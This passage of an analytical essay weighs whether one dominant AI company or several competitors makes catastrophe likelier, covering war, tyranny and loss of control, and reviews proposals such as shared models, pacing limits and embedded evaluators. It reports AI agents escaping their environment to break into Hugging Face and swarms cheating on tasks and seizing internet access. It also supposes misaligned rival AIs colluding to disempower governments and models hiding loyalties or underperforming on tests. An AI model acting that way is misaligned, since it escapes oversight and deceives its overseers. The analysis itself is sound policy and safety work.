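| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | 0 each | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | 0 each | Both start, and both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Neither starts |

Only the middle case is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks self-improvement is extremely dangerous should therefore not call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because at *r* = 3/2 starting self-improvement hurts even the player who starts it.

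This changes if the second process adds no danger, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. With *r* at 3/2, each player still prefers that nobody starts. But if one player will start anyway, the other may as well join and collect the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles alone, but if one does, the house will burn down or not regardless of what the other does. This is a "stag hunt", a game in which both players do best if both cooperate, but each will cooperate only if they expect the other to. Fearon doubts that two states would go to war over a problem like this if it were their only one, because they could talk to each other.

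Conitzer leaves out domination and attack, but both are easy to add. Suppose the damage from two processes adds up, as in the table, and that a player who is left behind loses a further 0.8 because the other now dominates it. Suppose also that it can attack at a cost of 0.3, with a 60% chance of stopping the other's process before it does any harm. Once the leader has started, the rival's expected payoffs are:

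| Rival's response | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1.55 | −2.30 |
| Start its own process | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Attack | −0.92 | −1.22 |

Fear of domination makes starting better than doing nothing even at *r* = 3/2, where in Conitzer's version nobody should start. At the higher level of danger, attacking is better still. At the lower level, the rival would rather join the race, but it needs chips to do that. If the leader has a dominant compute advantage, the rival can't join, and attacking becomes its best choice. The second premise of the argument therefore keeps rivals behind but also gives them a stronger reason to use force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something similar of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

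### How a leader could stay unchallenged

A leader might get too far ahead to be stopped before anyone noticed. At roughly the pace METR measured at Anthropic in 2026, this would be difficult, because rivals would have many months to see the lead growing. If research sped up tenfold, a company that kept a model secret for four months would make as much progress as it used to make in more than three years. A foreign government would have to discover this, believe it, agree on a response and carry it out within those four months. It would probably fail unless it had planned ahead.

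Rivals might also notice in time but be unable to do enough damage. This becomes more likely as companies build more data centres. If OpenAI and Anthropic control tens of gigawatts by 2028, an attacker would have to hit many sites, which would mean full-scale war. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could make attacks even less attractive by protecting the data centres, hiding how far the research has got, and promising massive retaliation. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on mutual sabotage without clear rules. A company could not carry it out alone, because it has no means of retaliating against a state.

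The most peaceful possibility is that rivals believe the leader's guarantees. Amadori and colleagues quote a plan by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer its adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept limits on their own AI. Aschenbrenner hopes this would prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage.

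If Fearon's argument applies here, the offer would come too late. Once the United States was certain to win, nobody could hold it to the deal. Its rivals would know this years earlier, while they could still attack, so the promise of a later offer would do little to calm them. A more believable guarantee would have to start before the United States was safe and require it to give something up, for example by letting rivals keep enough compute to defend themselves or by running the research as a joint international project.

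*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests two technical ways to make promises believable. Much better lie detectors could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty, but not whether their successors will. Developers could also build an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Rivals would need proof that the AI really would refuse and that nobody would later retrain it to comply.

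Proof of that kind requires inspectors, who would learn what an attacker would want to know: where the data centres are, how they are protected and how far the research has got. A leader that admitted inspectors would lose its secrecy at once and gain its rivals' trust only later, if at all. Until then it would be easier to attack, which gives a nervous leader a strong reason to refuse inspections.

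## Whether one leader or several makes catastrophe more likely

Preventing a single company from dominating AI would probably leave several companies with equally good AI, and that could also end in catastrophe. Three situations need comparing. A company might become dominant and stay dominant. It might become dominant while governments, rivals and thieves are still trying to take its position away. Or several companies might stay roughly level, as the leading ones are now.

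### How each situation could go wrong

A company with lasting dominance would probably use each AI system to build the next. If one of those systems had an unintended goal, it could pass the goal on to its successors without anyone noticing, just as a secretly loyal model could pass on its loyalty. If the company did keep control of its AI, the main danger would be tyranny, because whoever ran the company would decide what the most powerful AI in the world did. War would be unlikely, since an attacker could expect to be punished and gain nothing. Theft would also be unlikely, because a company strong enough to resist states could presumably keep out their hackers.

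Attacks on a dominant company could lead to any of these disasters. A rival government might start a war by bombing its data centres. The company might rush to make itself secure, rely on a system it hadn't tested properly, and lose control of its AI. Its own government might use emergency powers to take it over and never give them up. Thieves might copy the model, strip out its safeguards and pass it on.

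When several companies compete, each has a reason to skimp on safety to keep up with the others. A dangerous model would also spread more easily, because thieves could steal it from more places. But tyranny would be harder to bring about, because one company would first have to pull ahead, or several would have to work together, perhaps for a head of government. Foreign rivals would also gain less by attacking, because destroying one company's data centres would leave the others running.

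### Whether a large lead leaves time for safety

A company that is far ahead can stop to fix a safety problem and still be first, but one with a rival close behind might lose its place, so it has a reason to carry on without fixing the problem. Cotra accepts this, although she worries about companies overpowering governments. Keeping several companies at the same level could prevent that, but she says a tighter race leaves less slack for keeping AI under control, and she thinks such a balance would be hard to engineer.

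A leading company can pause for as long as its rival needs to catch up. If the rival is three months behind, the leader can pause for three months, whether both are moving at today's pace or ten times faster. If AI speeds up safety research tenfold, 30 months' worth of it might fit into those three months, but work that people have to do themselves would not speed up.

A big advantage in compute gives the leader much more time to work on safety. Suppose two companies start level, but one has nine times as many chips, so its methods improve three times as fast, as they would with λ at 0.5 in the growth model. The smaller company would need three years to match the leader's first year of progress, so after that year the leader could spend two years on nothing but safety before the smaller company caught up. This is the best argument for a single leader, but it depends on the leader choosing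 to stop improving its methods during that time.

That time might reduce the risk a lot. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares five plans that differ in the political will they need and the time they leave for safety work. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under the most demanding plan to 75% under the least demanding. Time explains only part of this difference, because almost nobody makes a serious effort on safety under the worst plan. The safest plan gets its ten years for safety work from strong international cooperation rather than from a dominant company.

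Fewer developers would also be easier to oversee. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to assess Anthropic alone, and few people are qualified for that work. Each extra developer is another that might ignore the rules. If five developers each independently have a 90% chance of keeping to a safety standard, the chance that all five keep to it is 59%. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single AI project, acknowledges that having several could make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

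But a leader that fears seizure may have very little time for safety work, even if it is far ahead. It has only until its rivals catch up or someone takes the lead away, whichever comes first. The company with nine times as many chips could spend two years on safety before its rivals caught up. If it expects a government to take it over in six months, it has six months at most, and it may want to use them to become too strong to seize. A larger lead gives the company more time before rivals catch up, but may bring a seizure sooner.

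*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, raises a similar problem with merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to the paper, a merged project could put more resources into security, but it might also provoke more serious attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. China might respond by speeding up its own research or blockading Taiwan. And if the United States had merged the projects to beat China, its politicians might find it hard to slow down at the most dangerous moment, even with a bigger lead.

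Forethought also gives the opposing argument that a country with a big lead has less need to race. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether rivals think the leader's dominance would be tolerable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if a project looked likely to become a world government, countries outside it might steal its weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes. It recommends offering those countries major benefits and believable reassurances, which a company in a hurry would struggle to provide.

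### A single point of failure

When one company dominates, one flawed design, one successful theft or one ruthless chief executive could be enough to cause a disaster. Spending two years on safety may make a flaw less likely, but if the company misses one, no other developer has AI strong enough to contain the damage.

Developers have gotten today's language models to behave reasonably well mostly by building them, seeing what went wrong and correcting it. Almost nobody predicted what these models would be like, and most safety research from before they existed doesn't obviously apply to them. When there are several developers, the others can learn from one company's mistake, provided that everyone survives it. A dominant company can learn from its own small mistakes, but its first big one would involve the most powerful AI in the world.

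Having more developers can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the working AI systems can contain the failed ones. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, independently of the others. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 41%, compared with 10% for a single company. If the working systems can contain the failed ones as long as they outnumber them, the risk is about 0.9%.

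The risk of having several leaders rather than one depends on whether AI makes attack or defence easier. A rogue system that only hacks computers might do limited damage if other companies' AI had already fixed most of the weaknesses. One that designed a deadly virus might kill millions before any AI could find a treatment. Human societies survive having some dangerous people because everyone else can usually stop them, but that would help little if a single attacker could do irreparable harm.

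### The case for several

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend having several superintelligences instead of one. They imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can take humanity's side. The second outcome seems better to them because an aligned minority may be powerful enough to protect people. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition of AI systems, as small countries do in alliances.

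The argument is much weaker for the number of systems likely to exist. With 100 independent systems, at least one will almost certainly be aligned, but with three, the chance is only 27%. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects few systems unless governments intervene. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that one to five companies might each run one to three top models in a million copies, so about ten minds would decide almost everything. With ten separate minds, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, and it would usually face eight or nine that weren't.

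Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that a minority of aligned systems might not save anyone. If the systems fought each other for a long time, people could die as bystanders. They tentatively prefer several systems to one, but accept that with enough conflict, a one-off gamble on a single system might be safer.

Several systems will stay in balance only if none of them can disable the others first. In their model, the first system wins outright if it can attack sooner than the second can appear and defend itself:

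attack time < lag + defence time

If the second system appears 15 days after the first and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, it is ready on day 18, in time to survive an attack that takes the first system 30 days to prepare. If it appears 90 days after the first, roughly the lag of the best open-weight model in December 2026, it survives only attacks that take more than 93 days to prepare. The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's November models was a matter of days, so those two would have a much better chance of keeping each other in check. These calculations assume that both systems seek power and that people do nothing to stop them.

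Competing developers can also watch each other while people are still in charge. Forethought argues that rivals have both the expertise and the incentive to expose a company's misconduct, and that a merged project could more easily hide secret loyalties in its models. Companies may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. But customers can reward the safer company only if they can tell which one it is, and so far they can't tell very well.

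In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares a world run by one supposedly perfect AI with a messy one in which almost everybody has access to powerful AI. He says plural societies have historically been more resilient and done more for their people's freedom and welfare, so anyone who wants a single AI should have to prove that AI is an exception. He expects accidents and misuse in the plural world but thinks people would cope, as they did with the printing press and the internet.

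The historical record is good evidence about political power but weaker evidence about AI, because AI can act on dangerous ideas, while a printing press could only spread them. Naam wants billions of people to hold some of the power, and having three or four companies would not achieve that. Their main advantage over one company is that no single set of values dominates. If one company trains its AI to favour its owners, people can use another's. This matters even if all the companies are well-meaning, because reasonable people disagree about what a powerful AI should do.

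### Racing, shared flaws and collusion

People inside the leading companies say competition is already making those companies take risks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

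A company that fears domination by another has a reason to race even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. Sam Altman's position in October is an example. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he told employees about three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which draws on that report, lists them as an international inspection agency, a merger of the main labs, and one company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He preferred the agency and opposed a single winner, but said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while others worked out an agreement.

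Companies in a close race do sometimes pause. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November it was still about level with Anthropic. A company therefore has some room to pause even when its rival is right behind it, although OpenAI paused only after an accident. Agreements could create more room, such as the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed to other labs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

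How hard several companies race depends partly on what they think the winner gets. A company can be careful if falling three months behind would lose it only some customers, but not if it expects the winner to control everything permanently. Belief in lasting dominance therefore makes competition among several companies more dangerous too. Someone who thinks a single winner would be a disaster may even want a company that can't win to race, because a smaller gap gives the leader less time to secure its position.

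Competition could also cause people to lose control without any accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and governments will replace people with AI wherever AI performs better, and that competitors will displace those who refuse. Like Hadshar, they expect voting to lose much of its effect once states no longer need people's work, and a richer AI industry could then lobby to replace still more people. The researchers think people could lose their influence irreversibly, even if no AI system ever tried to take over.

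A dominant company would be under less pressure to replace human decision-makers with AI, since no competitor could overtake it if it kept people in charge. But it might replace them anyway to save money or avoid disobedience. Competition between several companies would not necessarily remove people completely either. If keeping humans in control of the most important decisions makes a company only slightly slower, a modest tax or regulation might be enough to protect companies that do so, but if it halves their speed, only a widely enforced rule would work.

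Several systems provide protection only if they don't all fail together. The leading companies train their models in broadly similar ways, and Cotra thinks that training could easily give the systems incentives to undermine human control. If it did, every company might have the same problem. In the example of five companies, a majority failed less than 1% of the time because the failures were independent. If all five instead share a flaw that has a 10% chance of making them fail, they are no safer than a single company. They may be less safe, because they are still racing each other.

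Rival AI systems might also collude. Cotra describes a possible future where the American and Chinese armed forces both depend on misaligned AI. The two systems could have different goals and still work together to disempower both governments, since each would then be freer to pursue its own goal. Once humans had lost power, the systems would face their own commitment problem, but they might find it easier than governments do to prove their intentions, for example by letting each other inspect their code.

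There is already some evidence that AI agents cooperate against their developers' wishes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and obtain resources and internet access. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI are better evidence that one company's agents will collude with each other than that rival companies' systems would. Collusion is therefore at least as serious a problem with one dominant company, whose AI workforce might be a million copies of the same model, as with several competitors. With several developers, there is at least a chance that one of the systems will refuse to take part and will report the others.

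### Why lasting dominance could be worst for liberty

Lock-in means that people can no longer reverse an arrangement of power. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides, the people revolted or a foreign power invaded. A dominant company's AI could stop most of these events from ending the company's rule. It doesn't age, so it could keep enforcing a leader's orders long after the leader died. AI soldiers and officials wouldn't change sides unless their training had gone wrong, and AI surveillance could detect a revolt before it started. If the company could also overpower every foreign state, none of them could remove it by invading.

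Even a small probability of lock-in can be a very large part of the total danger. If a dictatorship has a 5% chance of ending each year, it lasts 20 years on average. If AI lowers that chance to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000 years. A 2% risk of the 1,000-year dictatorship would then mean as many expected years of tyranny as the certainty of the 20-year one.

Lasting dominance could be the worst case for liberty even if it never caused a war. There would be peace only because nobody could resist. A war over AI might kill millions of people, but it could leave several independent powers, and the survivors might rebuild free institutions. Dominance that rivals are still attacking is more violent than lasting dominance, but somebody might still break it up. It could also become lasting dominance if a government seized the company and then became unbeatable itself.

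Much would depend on who chose the AI's values before lock-in. Forethought expects a private company's AI to follow either its chief executive or the company's own governance, and thinks the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. It argues that going from one person in charge to 100 million people with a say is a far bigger improvement than going from hundreds of millions to the whole world. This measure is crude because it counts how many people have a say, not how well they are treated. A single ruler might be kind, but nobody could do anything if that ruler made a serious mistake or stopped being kind.

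Davidson and colleagues point out that an AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup would follow nearly the same steps. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. If a dominant company found better ways to make AI obey, it would reduce the risk of a takeover but increase the risk of a coup, because the people controlling the AI would have a more reliable tool. Davidson and colleagues add that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. This is hard to accept if the takeover kills everyone, but more plausible if the AI systems treat people decently.

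### Adding up the risks

The following percentages are invented to show how the comparison works and are not a forecast. "One leader" covers both lasting dominance and dominance under attack, because nobody can know in advance which one a leading company would have.

| Catastrophe | One leader | Several companies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 25% |
| War | 15% | 5% |
| Tyranny | 10% | 2% |
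| Total | 35% | 32% |

Simple addition assumes that only one of the three can happen. The spread of a dangerous model counts only if it leads to one of them. On these numbers, several companies are slightly safer, but small changes to the assumptions reverse the ranking:

| Change to the example | One leader | Several companies | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| War under one leader falls to 10% | 30% | 32% | One leader |
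| War falls to 10%, but tyranny under one leader rises to 15% | 35% | 32% | Several |
| Loss of control is half as likely in both | 30% | 19.5% | Several |
| Loss of control is twice as likely in both | 45% | 57% | One leader |

Having one leader becomes safer than having several if the risk of war under one leader falls below 12% and nothing else changes. But a leader that avoids war by becoming too strong for anyone to attack also becomes harder to remove, and the added risk of tyranny could cancel the benefit. Avoiding war by giving rivals believable guarantees might lower both risks.

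The totals also treat all three catastrophes as equally bad, but people who agree on every probability could weigh the catastrophes differently and prefer opposite policies. If a permanent tyranny is twice as bad as a war, the score is 45 to 34 in favour of several companies. If loss of control is twice as bad because it could kill everyone, the score is 57 to 45 in favour of one leader.

The disagreement is mostly about loss of control. Raising that risk by a fifth in both columns makes the totals equal, at 37%. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. That conclusion depends on its judgement that merging the projects wouldn't greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who expects a large reduction could accept everything Forethought says about power and still want one project.

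Experts' estimates of that risk differ widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. In the discussion published by Patel, Kokotajlo says people will probably lose control within a few years unless the companies slow down substantially. He and Ege Erdil disagree about how well future AI systems will treat people and how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

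If AI systems keep behaving as well as they do today, the risk of losing control of them is small with either one leader or several, and the case for several companies is strong. If they don't, one leader is safer only if it uses its lead to slow down and the extra time makes its AI much safer. Nobody has measured how much a few more months would improve safety.

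## Proposals to prevent dominance or make it safe

According to the first three premises of the argument, a company becomes dominant because its AI enlarges its lead, its rivals lack the compute to follow, and its lead gives it power over states. A proposal that makes any of these false prevents dominance. The fifth premise is that the leader can't make believable promises. Changing that would leave the company dominant but give others less reason to attack it. The fourth premise, that others can see the danger and intervene, is worth keeping true, because a company that nobody could watch or stop would have little reason to restrain itself.

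### Sharing the leader's model

In the June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) reposted, Jeremy Howard proposed slowing recursive self-improvement by having the lab with the top-ranked model stop using it for frontier research, while all other labs and users could go on using it. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition".

A rule that bars the leading lab from using its best model for research, but lets other labs use it, wouldn't necessarily stop progress, because the second-best lab could use that model to overtake the first. Suppose lab A's best model scores 174 and lab B's scores 171. A lab that does its research with the world's best model gains two points a month, and a lab that uses an older one gains one. Under the rule, B catches up after three months, when both score 177. Whichever lab then pulls ahead has to stop using its best model for research, while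 the other starts using it. The labs keep swapping places, and each gains about 1.5 points a month on average. Without the rule each would gain two, so the rule makes progress a quarter slower. Progress would stop only if A could do nothing without its newest model and B couldn't improve on it.

Howard's claim that the rule would also avoid "a dangerous power imbalance" is better supported. The rule slows whichever lab is ahead, so gaps shrink and the first premise no longer holds, but it does much less about the second. A leader with nine times as many chips as its rival might improve its methods three times as fast. If losing its best model halved its pace, it would still improve them 1.5 times as fast as the rival.

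Checking compliance would be hard. The leading lab would have a reason to hide its best model, or to make it do badly in tests, so that another lab's model ranked first. An inspector would have to see every unreleased model and judge which uses counted as frontier research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could learn to recognise AI research, but that separating safety research from capabilities research would be very difficult. The rule would also keep the top labs close together, leaving each less slack for safety.

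Howard himself doesn't want to slow self-improvement and would rather "democratize it as much as possible". He meant the rule for leading labs that call for a slowdown. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite and of saying it would sabotage others who tried to use its model for frontier research. The sabotage accusation probably refers to the system card (the technical document published with a model) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes a measure Anthropic introduced because recent models could accelerate their own development. Jonathon Ready wrote about the measure in a post headed "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know", which Willison linked to.

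Cotra proposes a milder rule, requiring a company to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wants to buy it. The leader could still use the model, so the gap would stop growing but might not shrink. In the earlier example of a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, releasing the research model on the first day kept the gap at 3.5 points, compared with 35 if the leader never released it. The rule would also weaken the third premise, because police forces and armies could buy AI as good as any the company might use against them.

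The rule would have to cover price, quantity and quality. Otherwise a company could charge more than any rival could pay, or sell a version that was secretly worse at AI research. Even a fair price would help the leader. If a rival pays $50 million for a year's use of the leader's AI running on one megawatt of computing power, and that megawatt costs the leader $12 million, the leader can use the profit to rent about three more megawatts for a year. Selling to rivals would then weaken the first premise but strengthen the second.

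Cotra's rule would also put dangerous models on sale. A company that built an excellent hacking model could not use it to find weaknesses in its own software without also making it available to criminals. Davidson and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, under which companies would share their strongest capabilities with several independent stakeholders, such as a rival company, a legislature's technical staff and a few public agencies. Fewer criminals would get access, but somebody would have to choose the recipients, and a chief executive planning to seize power would choose friends if given the decision.

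### Publishing the weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up much more control than one that sells access. It can't later withdraw the model, raise its price or see what people do with it. Publishing the weights makes the third premise much less likely to hold, because an army or a hospital could run its own copy without depending on a supplier that might cut it off. Outsiders could also search the model for hidden loyalties, although they might miss a well-hidden one.

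Open weights would weaken the revenue loop too, because the leader can't charge a high price for a closed model when other companies sell access to an open one that is nearly as good. The leader would have much less money for new chips, though it would keep the ones it had.

The main objection to open weights is misuse. People can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. If one person in a million wanted to use AI to kill as many people as possible, a model with ten million users would reach ten of them. Defenders of open weights can reply that the best open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so criminals will soon have similar abilities anyway. That reply is reasonable for most of today's models, but much weaker for models that could help design a biological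 weapon, because nobody can protect the world's population from a new disease in three months.

A law could instead require companies to publish their weights after a delay, so that defenders could first use the unpublished model to fix software. If AI improves by 14 index points a year, weights published after six months would be 7 points behind the frontier. If progress were ten times faster, they would be 70 points behind and of little use for keeping power spread out. The delay would therefore have to get shorter as progress sped up, even though defenders would need the time most then.

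If a law required the leading company to release its best model openly, anyone could confirm the release by downloading the file, but they couldn't confirm that the company wasn't holding back a better model. Few leading companies would release their best models voluntarily. The best Chinese and American open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, both come from companies that are trying to catch up.

### AI that obeys the law

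Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them differently. A company could then be far ahead of everyone else and still have an AI workforce that refused to help it overthrow the government. This proposal addresses only the third premise.

The effect of making AI obey the law depends heavily on who makes and interprets the law. A model that obeyed the law and ignored its developer's wishes might have allowed the Department of War almost exactly the "all lawful uses" that Anthropic refused. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar problem in which developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders. A rule against coups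 therefore has to specify whom the AI should obey when officials disagree.

The rule would protect foreign rivals even less. An AI that followed American law perfectly could still help the American government overpower China if Congress approved. The fifth premise would therefore still hold for other countries, since they have no vote in Congress.

The internal controls would have to constrain the company's own leaders. Davidson and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop senior executives from using a model without its safeguards, and AI systems used for research that refuse to build secret loyalties into their successors. Auditors would examine the models, the data and the training code, and several independent groups would try to make the models misbehave. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person could direct enough of it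 to stage a coup.

Hidden loyalties are hard to find, so it matters that several groups look for them. If each of five audits had an independent 50% chance of detecting a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one would succeed is 97%. But if all five relied on the leading company's own AI to search, they might all miss the same thing, and the chance could fall to 50% or lower.

A determined leader could remove the safeguards first and seize power afterwards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but think one person could not remove some safeguards, such as government oversight, alone. They want the other safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, since a leader who sees no clear opportunity may never try.

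Training a model to refuse when the company's chief executive tries to change its loyalties reduces developers' control, because the model might also refuse when engineers try to correct a real fault. Developers would have to train it to accept legitimate corrections and reject illegitimate ones, although the two could look nearly identical during training.

### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

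Outsiders have to check that the company follows these rules, and in autumn 2026 both leading companies gave outsiders unusually deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its arrangement with METR, which the company announced on October 15. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

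OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Under such terms, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November report, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

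A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The lack of authority is the more serious problem, because it would remain even if METR hired many more people with no ties to AI companies. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't end its supervision by cancelling an agreement.

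Evaluators mostly strengthen the fourth premise, because they give others a better chance of noticing danger in time. They could also weaken the fifth, since a promise is easier to believe when outsiders can check it. They would do little to reassure the Chinese government as long as they were American organisations whose reports the company could redact. A law could solve part of this problem by giving evaluators a right of access and letting them send unredacted reports to a public body. But more people would then know the company's secrets, and a thief would have more targets.

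### Who would have to slow down

Slowing AI research would weaken the first premise by keeping the leader from using its AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. It would also give governments more time to notice a growing lead. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause development, but only under strict conditions. According to Fortune (2026), the company wanted "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree to stop under the same conditions and to decide in advance what should start and end a pause. In a passage quoted in *What’s Happening Now*, Anthropic admitted that any lab could pause alone immediately, but said this "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve much less.

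OpenAI answered that month that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Others doubted Anthropic's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that Anthropic's call came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

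By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the slowdown to start soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

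Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government support for this, because some forms of coordination between competitors would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

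### What they would limit

The companies disagree about what to measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. Each lab would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

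A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the general case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to restrict "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and say that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. The two ideas fit together well if every company faces the same limit, because the leader then has to stop there while its competitors catch up.

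In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. This last objection matters most for dominance, because if every company had to stop pretraining at the same loss, the one with the most chips could keep its advantage by using the most compute for reinforcement learning.

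METR's Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), is not sure perplexity is the right measure either, but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A company could therefore keep improving quickly under a limit on compute, but under a limit on loss it could do so only by using the other stage of training.

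AI Futures Project proposes regulating how companies divide their chips. At least 70% would have to serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all of the results and code from the safety research. This removes most of the reason to cheat, because a company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would be giving it to competitors. But a company with more chips would still have more for capabilities research. A leader with 40% of world compute could use 2% of the world total for that research, 2.7 times the 0.75% available to a rival with 15%. To make the second premise false, a government would have to limit how many chips one company could use for research, regardless of how many it has.

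The same group suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. This resembles Howard's rule but applies to every lab and every new model, so nobody can use the frontier model to overtake the leader. The restriction gets tighter as self-improvement speeds up. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a nine-month-old model is 10.5 points behind, and at ten times that pace it is 105 points behind. The public would also probably get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would make a long secret lead much harder to build.

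### What Anthropic did alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation that included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In passages quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei recommends an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period. Anthropic itself would wait only 14 days, as an experiment.

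If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of the company's research about 16% of the time. A 90-day wait would keep its research one generation behind its best model. Häggström calculates that if six more generations led to an AI that nobody could stop, Anthropic's waits would add only 84 days in total. He thinks the company should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

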